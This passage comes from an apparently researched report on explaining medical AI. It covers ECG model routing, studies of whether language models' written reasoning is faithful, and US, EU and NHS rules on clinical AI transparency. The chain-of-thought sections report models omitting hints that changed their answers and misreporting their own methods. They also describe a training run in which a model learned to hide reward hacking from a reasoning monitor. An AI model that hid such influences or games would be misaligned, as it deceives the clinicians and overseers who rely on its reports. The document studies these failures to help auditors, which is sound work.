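| CPSC2018 | 64.5 | 59.8 | 77.5 | 70.5 |

These results support both Rudin and her critics. Using a fixed route did not reduce performance on the first two collections, but reduced it greatly on the third, which has nine labels and no structural diagnoses. For that collection, Jia and colleagues replaced the structure group with one for heart rhythm, so three rhythm disorders shared its eight numbers. They attribute the drop to this sharing, but dividing the 32 numbers differently lowered the score to 18.9. The comparison also understates ECGFounder's ability, because Jia and colleagues kept it frozen and trained only a simple classifier on its output.

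Setting the perfusion group to zero reduced TRACE's detection of heart attacks to chance but did not change its detection of conduction problems. The wiring guarantees this result, but it does not guarantee that the perfusion group contains only information about blood supply. On PTB-XL, a simple classifier using only the conduction group detected abnormalities in the ST segment and T wave, which TRACE assigns to perfusion, with an AUC of 0.87.

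Jia and colleagues also reassigned the groups to different diagnoses and retrained the model. The average AUC changed by at most 0.34 points out of 100, and the F1 score did not change significantly. They conclude that using clinically meaningful routes does not lower F1. But the result also shows that the names do little to improve the predictions. The designers chose the name "perfusion", but in training each group comes to represent whatever helps predict the diagnoses attached to it.

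Jia and colleagues distinguish between auditing a design choice and explaining one patient's result. TRACE sends every heart attack prediction through the perfusion group, whether the prediction is right or wrong. Knowing this route helps developers find the part of the model to repair when heart attack predictions go wrong, but it doesn't show a doctor which feature of a particular patient's ECG led to the prediction. The researchers warn that users might mistake an auditable route for a valid one.

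A fixed design could still settle part of the sepsis dispute in advance. If the hospital wants alerts that do not depend on its doctors' suspicions, the developers would have to limit the model's input to measurements that every patient receives on a fixed schedule. Leaving out test orders would not be enough, because a lactate result exists only if someone ordered the test, and the model could learn from the presence of that result. The developers would then have to check how many cases of sepsis the restricted model misses.

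## A model's written reasons and cited sources

A language model can write out its reasons, which a doctor can read far more easily than a heat map or an attribution graph. Suppose the hospital had asked a language model about the 71-year-old man, and it had answered that sepsis was likely because fever, a fast heart rate and a raised white cell count pointed to infection. The answer could leave out the colleague's test orders, as the display did, and still read like a full account of the decision.

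Researchers often accept a model's written reasons as an explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. In 217 of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, the method or a safety argument relied on the steps being a true account of the model's computation.

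### How a model writes its reasons

A model generates its written reasons one token at a time, like all its other text. A standard Transformer has no component that inspects the computation and reports on it. Training usually rewards correct answers and text that people like, and a model can produce both without accurately describing how it reached its answer.

Reasons that a model writes after its answer cannot have caused that answer. Reasons written first become part of the input for the answer and may well affect it. But the answer can still draw on the original prompt directly through attention, so it need not depend on the written steps. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a model still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after the step "144 = 12 × 12" was deleted.

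Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used features that work like a lookup table, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, alongside features that calculate. When they asked how it had reached the answer, its explanation was the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one. This explanation did not match what they had traced, but nothing in it looks wrong, so an auditor could not have found the mismatch by reading it.

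Other mismatches are visible in the text. A model may write that the long side of a triangle is 16 cm, then use the correct value, 13 cm, in the next step without mentioning the change. The final answer is right, but it doesn't follow from the written steps.

The strongest case for trusting written reasons comes from hard problems, where a model may be unable to reach the answer without writing down intermediate results. A language model probably depends more on its written working when it has to convert units, adjust a dose for kidney function and divide it over a day than when it recognises a textbook case of measles. Barez and colleagues accept that faithfulness varies by task for this reason. They also cite experiments in which models solved more problems after producing meaningless filler, such as a row of dots. Extra tokens give the network more computation, so an improvement in answers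 with written steps does not prove that the content of the steps caused it.

### The hint test

The standard test plants a known influence in the prompt and checks whether the model admits to it. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, record the answer, then ask again with a hint that points to a different option. If the answer moves to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful account should mention it. The usual measure is

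Admission rate = (answers that moved to the hint and mention it) / (all answers that moved to the hint)

If 60 of 100 answers change to the hinted option and 15 of those 60 mention the hint, the admission rate is 25%. The other 40 answers do not count. Some answers would have changed anyway through random sampling, so researchers should also repeat each question without a hint.

The test became well known through *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). In one version, the prompt contained worked examples with the options reordered so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for the new question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave other reasons for the chosen answer.

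Reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering, also often leave out what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested two of them with six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and an answer hidden in metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so detail in an explanation is not evidence that the explanation is faithful.

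Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used a different set of cues and measured an admission rate of 59% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 7% for the DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Reasoning training therefore appears to help, but a model's admission rate depends on the cues used.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with publicly available parameters on 498 questions, again with six kinds of hint. Overall admission rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Rates were lowest for hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%) and hints that gave the user's opinion (53.9%). Both kinds of hint resemble ordinary text in patient records, which are full of earlier diagnoses and colleagues'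 opinions.

Young also compared the reasoning the models wrote before answering with the answers themselves. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. He suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler possibility is that answers leave out most of the reasoning because they are shorter. In either case, a clinician who sees only the answer would miss most of the acknowledgements, so a decision record should contain both texts if the vendor makes them available.

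The scoring is also uncertain. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes a more basic objection, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any short text has to leave out most of a network's computation. A hint may also work by changing the written steps, which then change the answer, in which case the steps would be a true but incomplete account.

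This objection matters for judging written reasoning in general, but it would not help the investigator, who needs to know about the test orders. A low admission rate in the hint test shows that the text leaves out things that affected the answer. A high rate shows only that the model mentions conspicuous hints, and its other stated reasons may still have had no effect.

Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. One sign is that a model gives the same yes-or-no answer to a question and its reverse, and supports each answer with a different argument. Reasoning models did this less than others but still did it occasionally. A hospital could run a similar check by asking a model whether drug A is safer than drug B for a patient and then asking the reverse.

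### Tests on medical questions

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran the hint test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The hint stated an answer directly, for example "The correct answer is option B." The table shows the results when the hint was wrong.

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Chose the wrong hinted answer | Explanation mentioned the hint |
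|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 74% | almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | almost never |

Accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's greater openness did not make it more resistant to the hint. The test is harsh, because a model trained to follow instructions may treat the hint as an instruction, and real records rarely contain the answer. But a referral letter containing the words "known sepsis" comes close, and a doctor would want to know if the model had simply repeated that diagnosis.

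Afolabi and colleagues also tried the letter pattern from 2023, and it had almost no effect. The models wrongly chose the favoured letter in only 1% or 2% of cases. Newer models may no longer have that weakness, or these exam questions may have been too easy for the pattern to matter.

In the third test, the researchers had each model give up to five reasons for its answer and support each with an exact quotation from the question. They then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer, so most of the reasons were not individually necessary. Those reasons could still be true, since exam questions usually contain several overlapping clues to the same diagnosis.

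Afolabi and colleagues go further and say that deletions helped the models more often than they harmed them. They compare how often deletions corrected a wrong answer with how often they spoiled a right one. The first rate was higher for all three models, but the models had few wrong answers to correct, and GPT-5 had only eight. Overall accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points, so the deletions did more harm than good in total. The low share of necessary reasons is better evidence of unfaithfulness than this comparison.

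*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested several models on 150 questions from the same collection and found that correct answers often had less faithful explanations than incorrect ones. Easy questions could produce this pattern, since a model that recognises the case at once depends little on any single reason it gives. The paper also found that a model can repeat an answer with different reasoning, and that several models can agree on an answer for different reasons. A hospital therefore can't infer from high accuracy or from a second model's agreement that the stated reasons are the real ones.

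A 2025 benchmark, MedOmni-45°, added seven kinds of misleading hints to medical questions and scored models on accuracy, openness about the hint and resistance to it. According to Afolabi and colleagues, no model did well on all three measures at once. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) still calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers grade clinical reasoning, and names the deletion test by Afolabi and colleagues as the closest thing to a solution.

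All of these tests used exam questions, which are short, tidy and have one right answer. In the sepsis case, the investigator could apply the same method to the stored record. If blacking out the fever left the model's answer as "sepsis" but blacking out the test orders changed it to "heart failure", its written reasons would have left out the deciding factor.

### When training rewards better-looking reasons

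A developer might try to solve the problem by penalising bad reasoning during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident, when a penalty for reward hacking also acted on the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a good score without doing the task properly, for instance by writing code that passes a test but does not work. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

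In a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent. Anyone monitoring the run by reading the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

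This small run did not involve medicine or contribute to any released model, but other studies have found similar results. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which models trained against a monitor of their reasoning learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing to misbehave. In Anthropic's study, models that learned to exploit hints during training mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

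Medical vendors have an incentive to train models on their explanations, since doctors prefer a model whose reasons sound like their own. If doctors mark down every explanation that mentions a colleague's orders or a patient's insurance, the model may learn to stop mentioning these factors while still relying on them. Pruthi and colleagues deliberately trained models to hide this kind of reliance in their attention weights. An auditor should ask the vendor whether anyone graded the reasoning text during training and, if so, give less weight to explanations that mention no inappropriate factors.

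Without such pressure, written reasoning can help an investigator decide what to test. If the reasoning includes "the team has already sent cultures, so they suspect sepsis", the investigator can delete the entry for the cultures first. An entry may still have influenced the output even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

### What a citation can establish

A cited source is easier to check than a stated reason, because the reader can open it without knowing anything about the model. The reader has to confirm that the source exists, supports the statement, is current and applies to the patient. A clinician who can do this is also better able to review a recommendation independently, which matters under US rules on decision support.

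Models produce citations in different ways. A model without a search tool writes references from what it learned in training, and may combine a real author with a title that does not exist. A model with a search tool receives documents in its prompt and cites them as it writes. Some products search for a supporting source after the model has written its answer, so the source cannot have influenced the answer.

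A real source may not support the statement attached to it. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions, splitting each response into statements and comparing these with the cited pages. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one unsupported statement. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of being unsupported, only about one in six responses with five statements would be fully supported. Unless the responses were very short, the errors must therefore have clustered in some of them, so a clinician who finds one bad citation has reason to be more suspicious of the others in the same response.

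GPT-4o is now several generations old, so these rates are a poor guide to current products. A hospital can repeat the measurement on the product it plans to buy by having clinicians check a random sample of statements against their citations. Summaries need the same check, since many sentences in the CLINTRACE study were not fully supported by the source either.

An unsupported statement may still be true. When Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians rate answers to 30 patients' questions, the physicians flagged an invented fact in one of 150 ratings for Claude Opus 4.1 and in none for GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. They judged from their own knowledge rather than checking statements against sources, and may have missed errors outside their specialties. A correct statement with the wrong citation does less direct harm than a false one, but a clinician who opens the link loses time and cannot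 confirm the statement.

Even a perfect citation supports only the claim it is cited for. If the model had recommended two litres of fluid for the man with heart failure and cited a sepsis guideline, the guideline might well recommend fluid for sepsis, but it would not show that he had sepsis, that the advice was safe for his heart, or that the model had relied on the guideline. The investigator could test the last point by removing the guideline from the stored prompt and running the model again. If the recommendation stayed the same, the model could produce it without the guideline, though the advice might still be right.

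## How regulators check the decision logic of medical AI

Regulators seldom examine how a medical model reached a particular patient's result. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, they mostly check what a product is for, how well it performs and what its maker tells users. Some rules do call for the reasons behind a result, and the most detailed are American, because software there can avoid review as a medical device if it gives doctors enough information to check its recommendations themselves.

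### How a device gets through US review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device when its maker intends it to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease, with some exceptions that Congress created in 2016. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the agency has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology.

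The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and most AI devices fall into the middle one. Their makers usually have to show that the new product is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and tested performance to one already on the market. High-risk devices need their own clinical evidence.

Equivalent devices need not work the same way inside. According to the FDA's 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, an AI device can be equivalent to one without AI, but only if the two share an intended use and the AI does not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. In principle, a sepsis Transformer could therefore reach the market by comparison with a simple points score.

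The draft says a maker should describe the device's inputs and outputs, its users and their training, and its place in the clinical workflow, including how much it automates compared with current care. The submission should also cover risks, data, the model's design and training, validation, labelling, cybersecurity and monitoring plans. The FDA uses "validation" to mean objective evidence that the device consistently meets the requirements of its intended use. AI developers often use the word for tuning a model during training, which the FDA asks them not to do in submissions.

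For the sepsis model, reviewers would learn which measurements it uses, why it alerts at 0.60, who responds to the alerts and how often the alerts are right. They would also learn something about its internals, such as the type of network and how the developers trained it. All of this describes the model in general and would not explain why a 71-year-old man scored 0.80 at 02:14.

The FDA normally reviews a fixed version of a device and expects a new submission when the maker changes it significantly. AI models change more often than most devices, so a 2022 law allows makers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they intend to make and how they will test the results. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without another submission. A plan that tested only accuracy could miss a change in the model's explanations, like the one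 Yadav and Subbian found after retraining.

### The unfinished guidance on AI devices

The FDA's draft guidance dates from 7 January 2025 and is not final. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Even the final guidance would only contain recommendations, and manufacturers could depart from them if they satisfied the law in another way.

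In the draft, the FDA acknowledges that many models are opaque and rely on correlations that may not reflect any plausible biological mechanism. It responds by calling for transparency, which it defines as making important information accessible and "functionally comprehensible". A manufacturer could largely meet that definition by clearly describing the model's purpose, data, accuracy and weaknesses, without explaining any individual output.

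The FDA's draft gives heat maps as an example of a display that users can switch on or off. The agency wants makers to describe such settings and how they might affect users' decisions. This is sensible because a heat map can persuade a doctor to act, but describing the setting does not test whether the map faithfully reflects how the model reached its output.

According to RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance*, the American Medical Association praised the draft guidance's recommendations on labelling and on reporting test results, and urged the FDA to finish it. Another group objected that the draft encourages monitoring after sale but does not require it.

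### Software that doctors can check for themselves

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some clinical decision support software from FDA regulation. To qualify, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision without directing it. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that the maker does not intend anyone to rely primarily on the software.

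The FDA explains how it reads these words in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from earlier that month. For the fourth criterion, it recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- the intended use, including which professionals and which patients it is for;
- the inputs it requires, with plain instructions on how to obtain them, why they are relevant and what quality they need;
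- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, covering the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies;
- relevant information about the individual patient, including input values that are missing, corrupted or unexpected.

The last item would cover the missing lactate result in the emergency-department score, which the screen could report as "lactate: no result".

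Complexity and trade secrecy do not justify leaving out the basis, but the description of the algorithm can be quite general. The FDA mentions a summary of the approach, such as expert opinion, statistical modelling or machine learning, "which could include" the logic or methods used. It does not ask for parameters, attention weights or code. The description of the data should let a doctor judge whether the people in it resemble the clinic's patients, and the study results should show where the algorithm performs badly or has not been tested.

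The guidance most directly addresses individual decisions where it recommends showing "how the logic was applied for the patient". FDA gives three examples: matching the patient's data to criteria in a guideline, comparing the patient with a reference database, and ranking the options by a set scheme. All three suit software with explicit rules. If a guideline recommends a drug for kidney patients with a potassium level above a stated limit, the screen can show the limit next to the patient's result so that a doctor can see that the rule applies.

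A Transformer has no such list of criteria. It could display similar patients from a database, but this would describe the model's logic only if the model had used that comparison. Developers could also have the network extract facts from the notes, then apply rules from a published guideline to turn those facts into a recommendation. Only the extraction would remain opaque, and a doctor could check the extracted facts against the notes and the recommendation against the guideline.

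In one of the FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the fourth criterion, even though its labelling states the purpose, users and patients, and there is no time pressure. The developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but the maker gives no details on whether the development and validation data were independent, or on how the cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity. The maker also does not adequately disclose which information the software takes from the record and the radiologist's report, and the doctor has no way "to understand the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

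"Influenced" is a causal word, so a developer ought to list only variables whose effect it has tested, but the FDA does not specify any such test. The only check it mentions for the fourth criterion is usability testing, which some developers may need and which shows whether doctors can understand and use the information. A developer could pass with an attention map that doctors find clear but that highlights the wrong variables, like the altered maps in the experiment by Pruthi and colleagues.

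The guidance is stricter about sources. In another failing example, software ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies, but does not provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. A language model that recommends a drug and links to a guideline's front page would have a similar weakness, because a doctor would have to find the relevant passage and check that it applies to the patient before being able to review the recommendation.

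### Why sepsis alerts and image analysis stay under review

The hospital's sepsis model could not use this exemption, however good its explanations were. The FDA's examples of devices include software that detects a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and alerts a professional. Such an alert fails the third criterion because it gives a specific diagnostic output. It fails the fourth because a professional in an emergency is unlikely to have time to review its basis. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently.

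*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, explains that the agency stopped considering time under the third criterion in January 2026 but still considers it under the fourth. When only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation, provided that the software meets all the other criteria, including the fourth. Software that predicts a patient's risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can benefit from this if it predicts long-term risk, but not if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

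Image analysis falls outside the exemption because the first criterion concerns the type of input, so an explanation makes no difference. Software that measures a nodule on a CT scan is a device even if a radiologist can check every measurement. Software that drafts a summary from the radiologist's written findings may be exempt. A product that processes scans could therefore be regulated as a device while one that processes reports is exempt, even if both are built on the same language model.

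The rule also covers signals and patterns, including repeated measurements. A single potassium result is medical information, while readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern. Hourly heart rates and oxygen levels also count as a pattern when software uses them to detect deterioration, so a Transformer that monitors vital signs overnight would probably fail this criterion too.

American vendors can therefore skip FDA review by providing the reasons for a product's output, if the doctor has time to check them. Otherwise, they have to show the FDA that the product works. This makes sense for the doctor at 02:14, who could do little with a page of reasons. The investigator has weeks to examine the same alert, but the exemption does not require anyone to keep a record of the decision or test the explanation.

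### The discussion paper on generative AI

Software that writes free text is harder to test than a risk score, because users can ask it anything and it can answer the same question in different ways. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on such devices with 26 questions for the public. The agency's web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is not draft guidance and proposes no policy change. It also does not settle whether the ideas would need new legal powers.

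Observers disagree about whether the FDA has already authorised a generative device. The Congressional Research Service found none by June 2026. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an article by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, identifies one, UpDoc, which the agency cleared in December 2025. According to the article, a language model conducts UpDoc's conversation, but the medical decisions follow a fixed protocol. An investigator can check the protocol step by step, which makes the decisions much easier to audit than unconstrained advice from a language model.

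The paper places each function of a device on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts, ranging from giving information to directing someone to act, acting under supervision, and acting alone. The second is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Advice on treating poison ivy with hydrocortisone ranks low, while telling a person with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high, even though the software only supplies words. According to Innolitics, the FDA would not consider an instruction less directive because it included "talk to your doctor".

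The user's knowledge also affects the risk. The law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), notes that patients may be less able than professionals, and generalists less able than specialists, to judge whether an output is reliable. The firm connects this to the independent-review criterion. A tool may also start a conversation with general information and end it by telling a patient what to do.

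To evaluate a device before sale, the FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach inspired by how clinicians qualify. The first part is benchmarking, which means running the device through standard tests outside clinical care. Innolitics lists ten proposed elements in four groups:

| Group | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within the intended task, admitting uncertainty |
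| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, gathering information, calculation, communication |
| Generalisability | Consistency when a question is repeated or reworded, results across patient groups |
| Agentic conduct, where relevant | Planning, noticing errors in other software, asking a person before irreversible steps |

The second part is clinical confirmation, which could mean running the device on past patients' data or in a "shadow deployment", where it runs on live cases but staff do not see its output. Makers could also use actors as patients, have clinicians judge the device's answers to real cases, or carry out a prospective study. The FDA would match the evidence to the risk and would not always expect a prospective study. The law firm WSGR stresses that all these tests apply to the finished product. Good results for the underlying language model would not be enough, because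 prompts, retrieved documents and screen design also affect what users receive.

None of the ten elements requires a true account of why the device gave an answer. Testing some of them would still expose faulty reasoning through the device's answers. If a model changes its diagnosis when the tester lists the same symptoms in a different order, the order influenced the diagnosis, regardless of the model's written reasons. Tests of communication would check for wording that encourages automation bias, and tests of uncertainty would penalise false confidence. A device could pass all of these tests and still omit a colleague's test orders from its stated reasons.

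The paper also suggests a voluntary master file, in which the developer of a language model would give the FDA confidential information that device makers could refer to. Innolitics reports that the file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care, commitments to give notice of updates, and whether audit logs are available. The last two would be the most useful to a hospital investigator, because the companies studied by Abraham and Bucknall let outsiders verify so little. But the file would go to the FDA, not the hospital, and the FDA recognises that developers have limited incentive to disclose.

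### Testing before sale or monitoring afterwards

The most disputed idea in the paper is that the FDA might "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring after sale, as quoted in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Makers would repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and whenever the model changes, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for drift, a gradual change in performance as patients, data or software change.

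Innolitics strongly supports the exchange. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a model in one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It adds that companies could pay for monitoring out of revenue, whereas studies before sale can bankrupt them. Innolitics sells the engineering work that such monitoring requires, but its argument about changing models is still sound.

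Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more doubtful. She points out that the FDA has offered a similar exchange for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. She also notes that makers are supposed to derive the standard for passing a test from the device's design requirements, but the paper does not discuss how to write those requirements for software whose outputs vary.

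Monitoring has limits that more effort would not fully remove. If a device makes a dangerous error in one of every 1,000 outputs and clinicians review 300 outputs each quarter, the chance that their sample contains at least one such error is about 26%. Outcomes can also be misleading. If a doctor gives antibiotics after every sepsis alert, some of the patients who recover would have recovered anyway, so it is hard to tell a false alert from a successful treatment. Patients treated during the monitoring period would bear this uncertainty, so relying on monitoring is easier to defend for a tool that suggests follow-up appointments than for one that starts treatment.

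The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), called the two axes "a meaningful conceptual advance" but asked the agency to refine them and to exclude tools that are not legally devices. The trade group AdvaMed had already resisted broad monitoring duties in comments on an earlier FDA request. It argued that existing quality rules were adequate and that duplicate requirements could harm both safety and innovation, MedTech Dive reported.

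Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that makers still can't tell from the paper's two axes whether a function is a device, how much evidence each level of risk requires, or how the levels relate to the three existing device classes. Covington warned in August that formal policy could be months or years away. In October the FDA added draft guidance on generative AI to its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, as Taylor reported, so a first draft may come sooner than Covington suggested.

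### Disclosure inside health-record software

Much of the software that doctors use reaches them through the hospital's record system, which another part of the US health department certifies. A 2024 rule known as HTI-1 required certified systems to let users see 31 facts about each predictive tool that the system's developer supplies. These include the tool's purpose, uses to avoid, its inputs, how well the training data represent different patients, the results of outside validation, and the schedule for updates.

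This resembles a food label for the model. A hospital could learn from it that nobody had tested a sepsis tool on patients like its own, or that the tool uses test orders as an input. Knowing about the test orders would have helped the doctor in the sepsis case. The label would not show whether those orders had affected a particular patient's score, because the rule did not require an explanation for each patient.

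In December 2025 the department proposed dropping these disclosures as part of a wider cut in its certification requirements. A hospital that wants the information should therefore require it in its vendor contract, where a change in federal rules can't remove the requirement.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

EU device laws cover medical software and require an independent organisation, called a notified body, to check all but the lowest-risk products. The AI Act classes AI devices that need this check as high-risk and imposes further duties. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed those duties for medical devices to 2 August 2028.

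Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the product after sale and follow its operation in use. The article specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. The maker of a sepsis model must therefore decide which events are relevant, and could arguably comply with logs that record each alert but not the input needed to reproduce it.

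Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for medicine. If the family of the man with heart failure complained a year later, the provider might already have lawfully deleted the logs, unless the rules on medical records or devices required it to keep them.

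Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, "where applicable", its technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The phrase "where applicable" allows a product with no explanation feature, as long as the hospital can interpret the output in some other way. The provider must also explain how to collect and read the logs.

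Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. The article mentions interpretation tools as a consideration but sets no standard for how well they must describe the model. If a vendor relied on heat maps to meet this duty, a notified body could reasonably ask for deletion tests, although the article does not require it to do so.

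Another part of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lets a notified body obtain access to the trained model, including its relevant parameters, if all other reasonable ways of checking compliance have failed. The purpose of this access is to check the product, not to explain one patient's result. Still, a notified body with that access could run many of the experiments that an outside investigator can't, including patching and gradient-based attribution.

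In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act, where the high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly. The Commission could then add similar requirements to the device laws through later measures. Supporters of such a move want to spare makers two overlapping sets of rules. However, logging, transparency and oversight of AI devices would then depend on measures that nobody has written yet. The 2026 regulation changed only the date, so the direct duties would end only if the European Parliament and the Council adopted this separate proposal.

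### Whether patients can demand an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. An unnecessary treatment that put a man in intensive care seems to be a strong case for such an explanation.

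The right under Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which names uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Medical devices are classed as high-risk through the device laws in Annex I, so a ward sepsis alert that is high-risk only because it is a medical device does not give the patient this right. Annex III does include some medical software, such as systems for triaging emergency patients and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health services. A patient whom an emergency department's software ranked as less urgent could therefore have a claim.

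Where Article 86 applies, the hospital must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It could answer that the software rated the patient as low priority, that a nurse reviewed the rating, and that both relied on the recorded symptoms. The Act does not require the hospital to show that those symptoms produced the rating.

EU data protection law also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In a 2025 case about a credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that this information must explain the procedure and principles actually applied, in a form the person can understand, and that a complex formula alone is not enough. This is close to requiring that explanations be faithful. But the right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court has counted a score as such a decision when the person using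 it draws strongly on it, so the right might apply in a hospital whose doctors followed every alert, but probably not where a doctor examined the patient and weighed the alert against other evidence.

### NHS safety cases and the ECSF proposal

In England, health software must meet two clinical safety standards in addition to any medical device law. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that put the software into use. Under each, a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, oversees the work of finding and controlling hazards. The team keeps a hazard log, rates each hazard by severity and likelihood, and argues in a safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable.

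For the sepsis model, one hazard might be that a doctor takes an alert as independent evidence when it mainly reflects a colleague's suspicion. The manufacturer could control this by removing test orders from the input or by showing on the screen that the model uses them. The hospital could also train doctors and check whether they understood. Staff can use the standards to record problems with a model's logic, but the standards are for software in general and contain no method for finding out what a neural network relies on.

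A 2025 research proposal, the Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework (ECSF), would fill that gap by making explanations part of the safety evidence. It accepts attention displays only to corroborate other evidence in a safety argument. This is more cautious than treating the display as the model's reasoning, but whether it is cautious enough depends on the claim the display is used to support.

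Evidence supports a claim only if it would probably look different if the claim were false. An attention map with no weight on the insurance entry therefore gives little support to the claim that a model doesn't use insurance status, because the model can rely on that information without the map showing it. A safety officer could reasonably open a hazard log entry based on an attention map, but should require a deletion test or similar experiment before closing one.

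### Judging by results or by reasons

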